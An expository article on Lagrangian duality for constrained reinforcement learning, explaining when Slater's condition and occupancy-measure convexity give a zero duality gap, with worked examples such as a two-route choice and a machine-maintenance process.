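# Lagrangian duality for constrained reinforcement learning: when strong duality and Slater's condition hold

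## From a cost limit to a min-max problem

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error how to act, and receives a numerical reward for what it does. Constrained reinforcement learning adds a cost and a limit on it. The program must find the behaviour with the highest expected reward among those whose expected cost stays within the limit. Applications include electric grids, communication networks, robotics and finance.

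Lagrangian duality, a standard tool of optimization theory, replaces the limit with a penalty per unit of cost. Any ordinary reinforcement learning method can solve the problem for a fixed penalty, so the only remaining task is to find the right one. Whether the penalized problem has exactly the same best value as the original depends on the limit and on which behaviours the learner may choose from.

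### States, actions, policies and the limit

At each time step t = 0, 1, 2, …, the environment is in a state s_t and the agent picks an action a_t. The first state comes from a fixed distribution, and each later state comes from a distribution that depends only on the previous state and action. Each state-action pair has a reward r(s, a). A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) also gives each pair a cost c(s, a) and sets a cost limit d.

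A policy π gives the probability π(a | s) of each action a in each state s. It is deterministic if all these probabilities are 0 or 1. The policy class is the set of policies the learner may choose from, such as all randomized policies or only those a given neural network can express. Below, "best policy" means best within the class, so changing the class can change all the numbers.

A discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, shrinks whatever happens t steps ahead by γ^t. The expected cumulative reward and cost of a policy are

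V_r(π) = E[ Σ_t γ^t r(s_t, a_t) ]  and  V_c(π) = E[ Σ_t γ^t c(s_t, a_t) ],

where the expectation averages over the starting state, the environment's randomness and the policy's own. If r and c lie between 0 and 1, both totals lie between 0 and 1/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, then, a policy that pays the full cost at every step totals 100, and a limit of d = 5 asks for a twentieth of that. The constrained problem, also called the primal problem, is

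maximize V_r(π) over the policy class, subject to V_c(π) ≤ d.

Its best value is P*.

The limit applies to a policy's average cost, so individual runs can exceed it. For example, a policy that incurs a cost of 1 on a quarter of its runs and nothing on the others meets a limit of 0.25 exactly. If there are several costs, the policy must meet the limit on each. Much of the theory uses the opposite sign. *Convergence and Sample Complexity of Natural Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), for example, requires an expected utility V_g of at least b. Setting c = −g and d = −b converts that constraint to the form used here.

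### Why set a limit and not a weight

Many designers skip the limit and maximize V_r(π) − w·V_c(π) for a hand-picked weight w. But *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) points out that no straightforward relation links w to the cost of the resulting policy. Picking w amounts to redesigning the reward, which is already hard with a single objective.

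In *Position*, Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) argue at length for using limits instead of weights in deep learning generally. A weight has no meaning of its own because it is an exchange rate between two quantities in different units, and nobody knows the right rate in advance. A limit is in the same units as the cost, so a team can take it from a regulator or a contract, and it stays the same when the network changes.

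Tuning the weight also takes a lot of compute, since each guess requires a full training run. In one example from Ramirez and colleagues, at least half of a network's parameters had to be zero, and a bisection search over weights took seven runs to achieve this. In another, a classifier's average predicted probability for one class had to reach 70%. They tried 20 weights spanning six orders of magnitude. The 14 smallest left the average near 50% and the six largest pushed it to 75% or more, so none hit the 70% target. They then adjusted the weight automatically during training, using the same 20 numbers as step sizes, and 15 of the 20 hit the target. They concede that a finer grid might well have contained a good weight, but a user would have had to find it.

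Reinforcement learning researchers still run such sweeps. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a sweep over eight fixed weights from 0.3 to 1000, repeated for each environment. In the CarGoal navigation task, no weight preserved enough reward to meet the selection rule, so the fallback was the smallest weight, 0.3.

Explicit limits also help with accountability. Lowering a weight relaxes the requirement, just as raising a limit does, but it can look like routine tuning.

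A limit is not always the right choice. Ramirez and colleagues themselves recommend a penalty when the cost is something to discourage and no threshold separates acceptable from unacceptable. They also grant that constrained training can oscillate, and that a model may satisfy a limit on its training data but break it on new data, a weakness that penalties share. The argument for a limit is strongest when the threshold comes from outside the design process. If the designer has to guess d, an arbitrary limit has replaced an arbitrary penalty weight, though the limit is at least in units that people can understand.

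### Building the Lagrangian

Take the reward V_r(π). Measure how far the policy is over the limit: V_c(π) − d, a positive number for an unsafe policy and a negative one for a policy with room to spare. Charge a price λ ≥ 0 for each unit of that excess. The result is the Lagrangian,

L(π, λ) = V_r(π) − λ(V_c(π) − d),

and λ is the Lagrange multiplier. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same form.

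One feature looks odd. A policy under the limit has a negative excess, so the charge turns into a bonus for unused allowance, which the original problem never offered. The bonus disappears once an adversary picks λ after seeing the policy and makes L as small as possible:

- If V_c(π) < d, raising λ only increases L. The adversary sets λ = 0, and L equals V_r(π).
- If V_c(π) = d, the excess is zero and L equals V_r(π) whatever λ is.
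- If V_c(π) > d, raising λ lowers L without end, and the minimum is minus infinity.

So the minimum over λ returns the plain reward for a safe policy and minus infinity for an unsafe one. Nobody maximizing over policies would accept minus infinity while a safe policy is available. Therefore

P* = max_π min_{λ≥0} L(π, λ).

This is the original problem in different notation, so it is exactly as hard. The derivation requires no assumptions about the shape of V_r or V_c, or about the policy class.

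### Swapping the order

Now let the price come first and the policy respond to it. For a given λ, the dual function is the best Lagrangian value any policy can reach,

D(λ) = max_π L(π, λ),

and the dual problem is to make it as small as possible: D* = min_{λ≥0} D(λ). Whoever moves second has the advantage, and here that is the maximizer, so D* should be at least P*. The proof takes two lines. For any safe policy π and any λ ≥ 0,

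D(λ) ≥ L(π, λ) = V_r(π) + λ(d − V_c(π))

≥ V_r(π), because λ and d − V_c(π) are both nonnegative.

Minimizing the left side over λ ≥ 0 and maximizing the right side over safe policies gives D* ≥ P*. This inequality, called weak duality, holds for every CMDP and every policy class. It is useful in practice because D(λ) for any λ ≥ 0 is an upper bound on the return of any safe policy.

The duality gap is D* − P*. Here, strong duality means only that this gap is zero. *Constrained Learning with Universally Learnable Concept Classes* (2026) uses the term more strictly, also requiring that some Lagrange multiplier attain the minimum in the dual problem.

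One more definition recurs in nearly every theorem on the subject. Slater's condition holds if the policy class contains a strictly safe policy, meaning a policy π̄ with

V_c(π̄) ≤ d − ζ for some ζ > 0.

The number ζ is the slack. With several constraints, a single policy must satisfy all of them strictly. Ding and colleagues regard the condition as mild because a designer usually knows a policy that does so; for a robot, standing still often qualifies. The condition alone does not close the duality gap, because the textbook theorem also requires convexity.

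### What a fixed price buys

The dual problem is attractive because it is convex and has only one unknown per constraint. For any single policy π, L is a straight line in λ with slope d − V_c(π), and D(λ) is the upper envelope of all those lines. An upper envelope of straight lines is convex, so minimizing D is a convex problem even when the problem over policies is not.

The other attraction is that evaluating D(λ) is a familiar task. Both V_r and V_c are sums along the same trajectory with the same discount factor, so they merge:

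L(π, λ) = E[ Σ_t γ^t ( r(s_t, a_t) − λ c(s_t, a_t) ) ] + λd.

The last term does not involve the policy, so maximizing L at a fixed λ is unconstrained reinforcement learning with the reward r − λc. As *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) notes, the main practical appeal of the method is that algorithms for unconstrained problems can train on this adjusted reward without modification.

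What remains is to move the price. After finding a best policy π for the current λ, dual descent sets

λ ← max(0, λ + η(V_c(π) − d)),

where η > 0 is a step size. The price goes up if the policy is over the limit and down if it is under. The rule is a downhill step on D, because the line touching D at the current price has slope d − V_c(π). Practical algorithms seldom wait for a best policy. The one in *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) alternates between one improvement of the policy and one update of the price, and *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a similar alternation of gradient steps. The hand-picked weight of the earlier discussion is the special case η = 0, in which the price never leaves its starting value.

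### A choice between two routes

All of this fits into a problem with one state, one decision and two actions. An agent travels by a safe route, with reward 0.2 and cost 0, or by a fast route, with reward 1 and cost 1. The limit on expected cost is d = 0.25. A policy is a single number p, the probability of taking the fast route, and the class contains every p from 0 to 1. Then

V_r = 0.2(1 − p) + 1·p = 0.2 + 0.8p,  and  V_c = p.

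The constraint is p ≤ 0.25. Reward rises with p, so the best feasible policy has p = 0.25, and P* = 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.4. Slater's condition holds because always taking the safe route has cost 0, which leaves a slack of 0.25.

For the dual, write out the Lagrangian and collect the terms in p:

L(p, λ) = 0.2 + 0.8p − λ(p − 0.25) = 0.2 + 0.25λ + (0.8 − λ)p.

If λ is below 0.8 the coefficient of p is positive and the best response is p = 1. If λ is above 0.8 it is negative and the best response is p = 0. Either way,

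D(λ) = 0.2 + 0.25λ + max(0, 0.8 − λ).

| Price λ | Best response | Its expected cost | D(λ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | always fast | 1 | 1.0 |
| 0.4 | always fast | 1 | 0.7 |
| 0.8 | any p | 0 to 1 | 0.4 |
| 1.2 | always safe | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | always safe | 0 | 0.7 |

The dual function falls along the line 1 − 0.75λ until λ = 0.8, then rises along 0.2 + 0.25λ. Its minimum is D* = 0.4, which equals P*, so strong duality holds.

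The table also shows why sweeping over weights can be frustrating. The agent always takes the fast route at a weight of 0.79 and never does at 0.81, so only a weight of exactly 0.8 can produce an expected cost near 0.25. Even at 0.8, every value of p does equally well, so the weight alone does not single out p = 0.25.

### The multiplier as a price

The best multiplier is the reward gained by permitting one more unit of cost. It is 0.8 here because switching from the safe route to the fast one adds 0.8 of reward and 1 of cost.

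Let v(d) be the best achievable reward as a function of the cost limit d, often called the perturbation function. In the two-route problem, v(d) = 0.2 + 0.8d for limits between 0 and 1, a line of slope 0.8. Raising the limit from 0.25 to 0.35 therefore raises the best reward from 0.4 to 0.48. Beyond d = 1, the limit no longer binds, v stays at 1, and the optimal Lagrange multiplier is zero.

For any problem with strong duality and a best price λ*, a short argument of the kind Ding and colleagues give yields a bound. Take a policy whose cost is at most d + δ, where δ may be positive or negative. Its reward is L(π, λ*) + λ*(V_c(π) − d), which is at most D* + λ*δ. Since D* = v(d),

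v(d + δ) ≤ v(d) + λ*δ.

Loosening the limit by δ raises the optimal return by at most λ*δ, and tightening it by δ lowers the return by at least λ*δ. These bounds are close to the true change when δ is small but can be far from it when δ is large. In the two-route problem, raising the limit by 2 increases the return by 0.6, while the bound is 1.6.

Economists call λ* a shadow price. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (Rawat, 2026) computes λ* = 1.20 for a simulated factory that maximizes profit under a carbon budget of 31.35 tons. Making a unit with dirty energy costs 2 and emits 3 tons, while clean energy costs 5 and emits half a ton, so switching one unit to clean energy costs 3 more and saves 2.5 tons, or 1.20 per ton. The best policy randomizes between the two energy sources in one state, as expected when the price makes them equally good. When Rawat had a learning algorithm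 find the price by the update rule above, starting from zero, it settled at about 1.40, which is somewhat too high.

### Why the textbook theorem does not settle it

In convex optimization, Slater's condition guarantees strong duality when the reward is concave and both the cost and the set of choices are convex. The two-route problem qualifies because its reward and cost are both linear in p.

Without convexity, the duality gap can be large even when Slater's condition holds. Ramirez and colleagues give a one-variable example. Restated with a reward, the problem is to choose x between 0 and π/2 to maximize 1 − cos x while keeping the cost sin x within a limit of, say, 0.6. Slater's condition holds because x = 0 has zero cost. The best x within the limit has sin x = 0.6 and cos x = 0.8, so P* = 0.2. For any fixed multiplier λ ≥ 0, the Lagrangian is convex in x, so its maximum is at an endpoint.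 Its value is 0.6λ at x = 0 and 1 − 0.4λ at x = π/2. The larger of these is smallest at λ = 1, where both equal D* = 0.6. This is three times P*, and no λ makes the optimal x maximize the Lagrangian.

Reinforcement learning with more than one step is not convex in the policy either, because the probability of reaching a later reward is a product of action probabilities. In an example from Ding and colleagues, the agent makes two decisions in a row and collects a reward of 1 only if it goes right at the first state and up at the second. If it goes right with probability y and then up with probability z, the expected reward is yz. A policy with y = z = 3/4 earns 9/16, and one with y = z = 1/4 earns 1/16, for an average of 5/16. The policy halfway between them, y = z = 1/2, earns only 4/16, whereas a concave function would give it at least the average.

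The set of safe policies can also be nonconvex. Suppose that, in the same example, going right and then not going up has a cost of 1, so the expected cost is y(1 − z), and the limit is 0.1. The policies y = z = 10/11 and y = z = 1/11 are both safe, with an expected cost of about 0.083, but the policy halfway between them is unsafe, with an expected cost of 0.25.

Changing the parameters does not fix the argument. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) proves that expected reward can fail to be concave both in the action probabilities and in softmax parameters, the unrestricted numbers that a network usually outputs and then exponentiates and rescales into probabilities. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) shows that concavity in softmax parameters can fail even for a single decision among three actions, where expected reward is linear in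 the probabilities.

A proof of strong duality for reinforcement learning therefore needs a source of convexity other than the policy. Paternain and colleagues proved that the duality gap is zero under Slater's condition when rewards are bounded and the policy class contains every randomized policy. They described each policy by its occupancy measure, the discounted share of time it spends in each state-action pair.

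## A finite decision process with every randomized policy allowed

The zero-gap theorem of Paternain and colleagues covers any number of costs and both finite and continuous state and action spaces. For a finite process with one cost, the proof mostly involves keeping track of where the agent spends its time.

### A machine that needs maintenance

*Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2025) analyses a process with two states, which can be pictured as a machine at work and in maintenance. The machine starts at work. At each working step, the agent tries to start maintenance with probability x and otherwise leaves the machine running. Each attempt succeeds with probability 0.5. After one step of maintenance, the machine always returns to work. The discount factor is 0.5.

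Let V_0 be the expected discounted time at work and V_1 the expected discounted time in maintenance. The agent maximizes V_0 while keeping V_1 at least ρ. In the usual form, each maintenance step has a cost of −1 and the limit is d = −ρ.

A working step counts 1. The next step is again a working step with probability 1 − x/2. Otherwise the machine spends a step in maintenance and is back at work one step later, with the discount applied twice. So

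V_0 = 1 + 0.5(1 − x/2)V_0 + 0.25(x/2)V_0,

which gives

V_0 = 1/(0.5 + 0.125x)  and  V_1 = 0.25x/(0.5 + 0.125x).

The two always add up to 2, because the machine is in one state or the other at every step and 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2.

| x | V_0 | V_1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 4/9 | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| 1/2 | 1.778 | 0.222 |
| 1 | 1.6 | 0.4 |

The textbook theorem requires V_0 to be concave in x, but it is not. A concave function would be at least 1.8 at x = 1/2, the average of its values at 0 and 1, while V_0 is only 1.778 there. The average of the two extreme policies' values, (1.8, 0.2), is still attainable, but at x = 4/9 instead of 1/2.

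That is enough for duality, because the Lagrangian depends on a policy only through its total reward and total cost. P* and D* therefore depend only on which pairs of these totals the policies can reach. For the machine, the reachable pairs form a line segment from (2, 0) to (1.6, 0.4).

Computing both values confirms it. For ρ between 0 and 0.4, the best policy does exactly the required maintenance, so P* = 2 − ρ. The Lagrangian is

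V_0 + λ(V_1 − ρ) = 2 − λρ + (λ − 1)V_1,

and V_1 can be anything from 0 to 0.4, so

D(λ) = 2 − λρ + 0.4·max(0, λ − 1).

If ρ is strictly between 0 and 0.4, the dual function falls until λ = 1 and rises afterwards. Its minimum is D* = 2 − ρ, which equals P*. The minimum is at λ = 1 because every unit of time in maintenance is a unit of time not at work. Ma and colleagues derive formulas for P* and D* with a general discount factor and success rate, and these also agree when the success rate is known.

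### Occupancy measures

The machine is unusually simple because its two totals have a fixed sum. In a larger process the reachable pairs of reward and cost usually fill a two-dimensional region, and the question is whether that region is convex. To answer it, describe each policy by its occupancy measure,

q_π(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σ_t γ^t Pr(s_t = s, a_t = a).

The factor 1 − γ makes the entries add up to 1, as shares of time should.

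Reward and cost are linear in these shares. The expected reward at time t is the sum of Pr(s_t = s, a_t = a)·r(s, a) over all state-action pairs. Adding over time with the discount gives

V_r(π) = (1/(1 − γ)) Σ_{s,a} q_π(s, a) r(s, a),

and the same formula with c in place of r gives V_c(π). The products of action probabilities that spoiled concavity are still there, but they are now inside q_π.

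Not every list of shares is possible, since an agent cannot spend time in a state without getting there. Write p_0(s) for the probability of starting in s and P(s | s', a') for the probability of moving to s after taking a' in s'. The shares must satisfy one flow constraint for each state s,

Σ_a q(s, a) = (1 − γ)p_0(s) + γ Σ_{s',a'} P(s | s', a') q(s', a'),

and none may be negative. The left side is the time spent in s. The right side counts the time that comes from starting in s and the time that comes from arriving there. Summing the constraints over all states shows that the shares add up to 1, so this needs no separate constraint.

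The machine has three shares: q_run for leaving it running, q_try for trying to start maintenance, and q_m for maintenance itself. Their flow constraints are

q_run + q_try = 0.5 + 0.5(q_run + 0.5·q_try + q_m)  and  q_m = 0.25·q_try.

Never trying gives (q_run, q_try, q_m) = (1, 0, 0), and always trying gives (0, 0.8, 0.2). The average of the two is (0.5, 0.4, 0.1), which also satisfies both constraints.

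To turn shares back into a policy, divide the time spent on each action by the total time in that state:

π(a | s) = q(s, a) / Σ_{a'} q(s, a').

In a state where the policy spends no time, it can choose any action. The averaged shares give x = 0.4/(0.5 + 0.4) = 4/9. This is below one half because the policy that always tries spends less of its time at work, and so contributes fewer of the decisions made there.

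We still need to check that the recovered policy produces the shares it came from. Let w(s) be the total share of state s, so that q(s, a) = w(s)π(a | s). Substituting this into the flow constraints shows that w equals (1 − γ) times the starting distribution plus γ times the result of moving w one step ahead under π. The policy's true shares of time satisfy the same equation. The difference between any two solutions equals γ times its own one-step-ahead version, and one step of a random process cannot increase the total absolute size of a difference. Since γ is below 1, the difference must be zero, so w matches the policy's true shares. *Constrained Bilevel Reinforcement Learning via Approximate Lower-Level Responses* (2026) uses this argument for continuous states, and Grontas, Tsiamis and Lygeros (2024), in *Operator Splitting for Convex Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, cite the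 finite version from Eitan Altman's textbook *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999).

The occupancy measures of randomized policies are therefore exactly the nonnegative solutions of the flow constraints. Because these constraints are linear, any weighted average of two solutions is also a solution, so the set is convex. It is a polytope whose corners are the occupancy measures of deterministic policies.

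Letting policies use memory does not enlarge the set. Borkar (1988) proved in *A Convex Analytic Approach to Markov Decision Processes* that every policy, even one that depends on the whole history, has the same occupancy measure as some policy that depends only on the current state. For example, suppose an operator tosses a coin on the first day and then either never tries maintenance or always tries it. The expected totals are (1.8, 0.2). An operator with no memory gets the same totals by trying maintenance with probability 4/9 at each working step.

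### The linear program and its dual

With occupancy measures as the unknowns, the constrained problem becomes a linear program:

maximize (1/(1 − γ)) Σ_{s,a} q(s, a) r(s, a)

subject to (1/(1 − γ)) Σ_{s,a} q(s, a) c(s, a) ≤ d, the flow constraints, and q(s, a) ≥ 0.

If the transition probabilities are known, a standard solver can find the best q, and dividing as above gives the best policy. For the machine with ρ = 0.2, the solution is (0.5, 0.4, 0.1). Grontas and colleagues warn that the number of constraints makes this slow even for fairly small processes. A reinforcement learner also usually does not know the transition probabilities, so the program is useful here mainly for proving results.

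Every linear program has a dual, with one variable for each constraint of the original. Here the dual has a number u(s) for each flow constraint and a price λ ≥ 0 for the cost limit. After rescaling, it is

minimize Σ_s p_0(s)u(s) + λd

subject to u(s) ≥ r(s, a) − λc(s, a) + γ Σ_{s'} P(s' | s, a)u(s') for every s and a.

For a fixed λ, the smallest u(s) that satisfies the constraints is the largest discounted total of r − λc that any policy can collect from s. The online notes *Linear programming formulation* derive the version without a cost limit, where the smallest u is the ordinary optimal value function. With the smallest u, the quantity to minimize is D(λ), so the dual of the linear program is the Lagrangian dual problem written with one extra unknown per state.

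For the machine, the constraints at λ = 1 are

u_work ≥ 1 + 0.5·u_work,

u_work ≥ 1 + 0.25·u_work + 0.25·u_maint,

u_maint ≥ 1 + 0.5·u_work.

Setting both unknowns to 2 satisfies all three constraints with equality and gives a dual objective of 2 − ρ, so no policy with enough maintenance spends more than 2 − ρ of discounted time at work. The first two constraints both hold with equality because, at this value of the multiplier, leaving the machine running and trying maintenance are equally good.

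The linear program also limits how much randomness an optimal policy needs. If a linear program has a solution, it has one at a corner, and a corner has at most as many positive entries as there are constraints, not counting the requirement that entries be nonnegative. Here there is one flow constraint per state and one cost limit, so a corner has at most one more positive entry than there are states. Some optimal policy therefore randomizes in at most one state, and only between two actions. This is why the policy for Rawat's factory under a carbon budget randomized in one state. Piunovskiy and Zhang (2024), in *Extreme occupation measures in Markov decision processes with an absorbing state*, prove a related result for much more general state spaces. Under mild conditions, a problem with J constraints has an optimal solution that is a mixture of the occupancy measures of at most J + 1 deterministic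 policies.

### Why the gap is zero

Paternain and colleagues show that v(d), the best achievable reward at limit d, is concave because the occupancy set is convex. They then show that this concavity and Slater's condition together give strong duality.

For concavity, take two limits d_1 and d_2 that some policies can meet, and let π_1 and π_2 be best policies for them, with occupancy measures q_1 and q_2. Pick a weight m between 0 and 1. The mixture m·q_1 + (1 − m)·q_2 satisfies the flow constraints, so it belongs to some policy π_m. By linearity, that policy's cost is

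m·V_c(π_1) + (1 − m)·V_c(π_2) ≤ m·d_1 + (1 − m)·d_2,

so it meets the mixed limit, and its reward is m·v(d_1) + (1 − m)·v(d_2). The best reward at the mixed limit can only be higher:

v(m·d_1 + (1 − m)·d_2) ≥ m·v(d_1) + (1 − m)·v(d_2).

This inequality is the definition of concavity. If no policy can meet one of the limits, v is minus infinity there, so the inequality holds trivially.

From here Paternain and colleagues cite a standard theorem of convex analysis, which they call Fenchel-Moreau. With a single cost, the step takes only a few lines. Under Slater's condition, policies exist that meet limits down to d − ζ, so v is finite on both sides of d. At such a point, a concave function has a supporting line, a straight line that touches the graph at d and never passes below it. Call its slope λ*. Raising the limit never lowers the best reward, so λ* ≥ 0, and for every other limit d',

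v(d') ≤ v(d) + λ*(d' − d).

Now take any policy π, safe or not, and set d' = V_c(π). The policy meets this limit by definition, so its reward is at most v(d'). Since v(d) = P*,

V_r(π) ≤ P* + λ*(V_c(π) − d).

Moving the last term to the left gives L(π, λ*) ≤ P*. This holds for every policy π, so D(λ*) ≤ P*, and hence D* ≤ P*. Weak duality gives D* ≥ P*, so D* = P* and λ* is an optimal Lagrange multiplier.

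*Constrained Bilevel Reinforcement Learning via Approximate Lower-Level Responses* gives the same argument geometrically. Each policy is a point with its cost on the horizontal axis and its reward on the vertical axis, and these points fill a convex region. No policy lies in the quadrant where the cost is below d and the reward is above P*, because it would satisfy the constraint and earn more than the optimal reward. A straight line must therefore separate the region from the quadrant. If the line is not vertical, its slope is the Lagrange multiplier. The proof uses Slater's condition only to rule out a vertical line, which would have to lie at cost d with every policy on it or to its right, whereas a strictly safe policy lies to its left.

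The slack also limits how high the price can go. At λ*, no policy has a Lagrangian value above P*, and a strictly safe policy π̄ has at least V_r(π̄) + λ*ζ. So

λ* ≤ (P* − V_r(π̄))/ζ.

For the machine with ρ = 0.2, always trying has a reward of 1.6 and a slack of 0.2, while P* = 1.8. The bound is therefore (1.8 − 1.6)/0.2 = 1, which equals λ*. An algorithm that knows neither P* nor V_r(π̄) needs a looser bound. If no single reward is larger than R in absolute value, P* and V_r(π̄) differ by at most 2R/(1 − γ), so λ* ≤ 2R/((1 − γ)ζ). This bound is 20 for the machine, which still gives the algorithm a finite range to search.

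Paternain and colleagues allow the states to form any compact set in Euclidean space, but their proof takes the convexity and compactness of the occupancy set from Borkar's 1988 theorem, which covers only countably many states. The 2026 bilevel paper gives a full proof for continuous states and finitely many actions, assuming that transition probabilities, rewards and costs vary continuously with the state and that the transitions have densities. In a finite process, the occupancy set is a polytope, so it is convex and compact without these assumptions.

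### Two other ways to prove it

For a finite process, the quickest way to prove strong duality is through linear programming. A linear program and its dual have the same value if the program has a feasible point and its objective cannot grow without bound. Both conditions hold if at least one policy satisfies the safety constraints, even if only with equality. *Stochastic dominance-constrained Markov decision processes* (2012) notes that, for constraints linear in the occupancy measure, linear programming duality does not depend on Slater's condition. Slater's condition is therefore sufficient but not necessary for a zero duality gap in a finite process. This argument does not automatically extend to infinitely many states, where a linear program and its dual can have different values.

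The minimax theorem gives a third proof. Written in terms of occupancy measures, the Lagrangian is linear in q for a fixed λ and linear in λ for a fixed q. The theorem lets us swap the maximum and minimum of such a function if the sets of allowed q and λ are both convex and one of them is also closed and bounded, as the occupancy polytope is. This turns the problem into a zero-sum game between a player who chooses q and an opponent who chooses λ. *A Best-of-Both-Worlds Algorithm for Constrained MDPs with Long-Term Constraints* (2023) uses this formulation. Kurano, Nakagami and Huang prove a saddle-point theorem for constrained processes whose objective is the long-run average reward.

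Unlike linear programming duality, the minimax argument still applies when the Lagrangian is not linear. *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (2024) adds regularization terms to the Lagrangian, which remains concave in the occupancy measure and becomes strongly convex in λ. A saddle point therefore exists, and dividing the occupancy of each state-action pair at that point by the total for its state gives a policy.

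All three proofs depend on the convexity of the occupancy set. The proof that uses v(d) has the advantage of identifying the Lagrange multiplier as the slope of v at the constraint limit.

### What was known before 2019

Most of this is older than the paper by Paternain and colleagues. In his handbook chapter *Convex Analytic Methods in Markov Decision Processes*, Borkar traces the approach to Alan Manne's linear program for finite processes. In a 1988 article, Borkar proved that, for countably many states, the occupancy measures form a compact convex set whose extreme points come from deterministic policies. He also briefly indicated applications to constrained problems.

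The duality result had also been published already. Altman (1998), in *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria*, studied the Lagrangian approach for countable state spaces, with discounted cost as a special case. He proved that the linear program and its dual have no gap under suitable conditions, and he needed no Slater-type condition to approximate the problem with finitely many states. Routledge's contents list for his 1999 textbook includes a chapter on discounted cost, with sections on the occupancy measure and the primal linear program, the Lagrangian approach, the dual program and the number of randomizations. Like the 2019 theorem, a theorem in *Continuous-time Markov Decision Processes with Finite-horizon Expected Total Cost Criteria* (2014) assumes that some policy satisfies every constraint with strict inequality and derives strong duality from the convexity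 of a set.

Later papers credit different people for strong duality. *A Best-of-Both-Worlds Algorithm for Constrained MDPs with Long-Term Constraints* calls strong duality under Slater's condition well known and cites Altman, as do Ma and colleagues. *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (2025) attributes the result to Paternain and colleagues. Altman has the better claim for finite processes. The 2019 paper by Paternain and colleagues brought the result to reinforcement learning researchers, who were already running primal-dual algorithms without it, and added an analysis of policies with finitely many parameters.

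### An objection to Slater's condition

In the published NeurIPS reviews of the paper by Paternain and colleagues, one reviewer raised two objections to the theorem. First, Slater's condition is normally a condition on convex problems, and the authors say that theirs is not convex. Second, in the usual account Slater's condition implies a zero duality gap, so the theorem seemed to assume its own conclusion. The reviewer also had little intuition for which reward functions would satisfy the condition.

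In the reply posted by NeurIPS, the authors explained that they meant only that some policy is strictly feasible, meaning it stays strictly within every limit. This condition implies nothing about the shape of the rewards or constraints.

The reply is right that the theorem is not circular. The textbook theorem assumes both convexity and a strictly feasible point, and the reviewer used "Slater's condition" to mean both. A strictly feasible point alone does not guarantee a zero duality gap. For example, the one-variable problem with reward 1 − cos x has a strictly feasible point but a gap of 0.4. The reinforcement learning theorem gets convexity from the occupancy set instead of assuming it. The reviewer still had reason to ask for a definition, because the printed theorem assumes Slater's condition without defining it.

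After reading the reply, the reviewer agreed that proving a zero gap from the existence of a strictly safe policy is not trivial, but still found the assumption strong because a designer may set the limits at will. That is true, but the assumption is easy to state and, in principle, to check. One can train a policy to minimize the cost alone and compare its cost with the limit d. A strictly safe policy exists exactly when the lowest achievable cost is below d. The machine can reach a maintenance time of at most 0.4, so it has a strictly safe policy whenever ρ is below 0.4.

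Altman's abstract mentioned the duality gap in an operations research journal. Twenty-one years later, another reviewer thought the main result of the paper under review was important and had found no other work on constrained reinforcement learning that mentioned the gap.

### What the proof assumes

The proof requires reward and cost to be expected sums over time, because only then are they linear in the occupancy measure. Borkar lists other objectives that work with a suitable occupancy measure: totals over a fixed number of steps, totals until the process leaves a given region, and long-run averages. The exception he gives is risk-sensitive cost, which is the expected exponential of the total cost. The exponential turns the sum of step costs into a product, so the occupancy measure no longer determines the result.

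The policy-mixing argument in the proof also works if the constraint is a convex but nonlinear function of the occupancy measure. Grontas and colleagues give examples, such as keeping the agent's occupancy measure close to an expert's. However, duality is less useful in practice for these constraints. The penalty is no longer a sum of per-step costs, so fixing the Lagrange multiplier does not produce an ordinary reinforcement learning problem.

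Reward and cost must also share one discount factor. Otherwise each has its own occupancy measure, and a policy that matches the average of two policies in one measure may not match it in the other. Suppose that the discount factor is 0.9 for time at work and 0.5 for time in maintenance, and that V_1 must be at least 0.2. The agent still needs x ≥ 4/9, and at x = 4/9 the discounted time at work is 1/(0.1 + 0.045x) = 8.33. Never trying gives 10 and always trying gives 6.90, so their average is 8.45, which no x ≥ 4/9 reaches. For any fixed multiplier, one of these two extremes is a best response, so the dual value is also 8.45 and the duality gap is about 0.115. An agent can reach 8.45 if it tosses a coin at the start to choose between the extremes and remembers the outcome, so memory helps here, unlike with a single discount factor.

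The transition probabilities must be fixed because the flow constraints use only one set. Ma and colleagues designed their machine example to show that a duality gap can occur when the success rate of maintenance is uncertain and the agent must prepare for the worst case.

Finally, the policy recovered from a mixture must belong to the policy class. It always does when every randomized policy is allowed, but *Deterministic Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Continuous-Space Constrained MDPs* (2024) notes that the occupancy argument fails for deterministic policies. A neural network may also be unable to express the mixture.

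## A limit that no policy can beat

In a finite process, linear programming duality makes the duality gap zero whether or not a strictly safe policy exists, meaning one whose cost is below the limit. Problems where the lowest achievable cost equals the limit have no such policy, so they show what Slater's condition adds.

### One decision, many actions

An agent makes a single decision. Action 0 has reward 0 and cost 0. Actions 1, 2, …, N each have reward 1, and action n has cost 1/n. The agent may randomize, and the limit on expected cost is 0. Any policy that might choose an action other than 0 has a positive expected cost, so the only safe policy is to always choose action 0, and P* = 0. That policy meets the limit with equality, so Slater's condition fails.

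At a price λ, action n is worth 1 − λ/n and action 0 is worth 0. Action N is the cheapest of those with a reward, so

D(λ) = max(0, 1 − λ/N).

This falls to 0 at λ = N and stays there. The duality gap is zero, but every optimal multiplier is at least N.

Now suppose the list of actions is infinite. At λ = 1000, action 1,000,000 is still worth 0.999, and later actions are worth even closer to 1. The same happens at every λ, so no value of λ deters the agent from violating the constraint. If D(λ) is defined as the least upper bound of the Lagrangian, then D(λ) = 1 at every λ, so D* = 1 while P* = 0.

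Raising the limit to 0.01 gives action 0 a slack of 0.01. Action 100 now meets the limit, so P* = 1. The dual function becomes 1 + 0.01λ, whose minimum is 1 at λ = 0, so the duality gap is zero.

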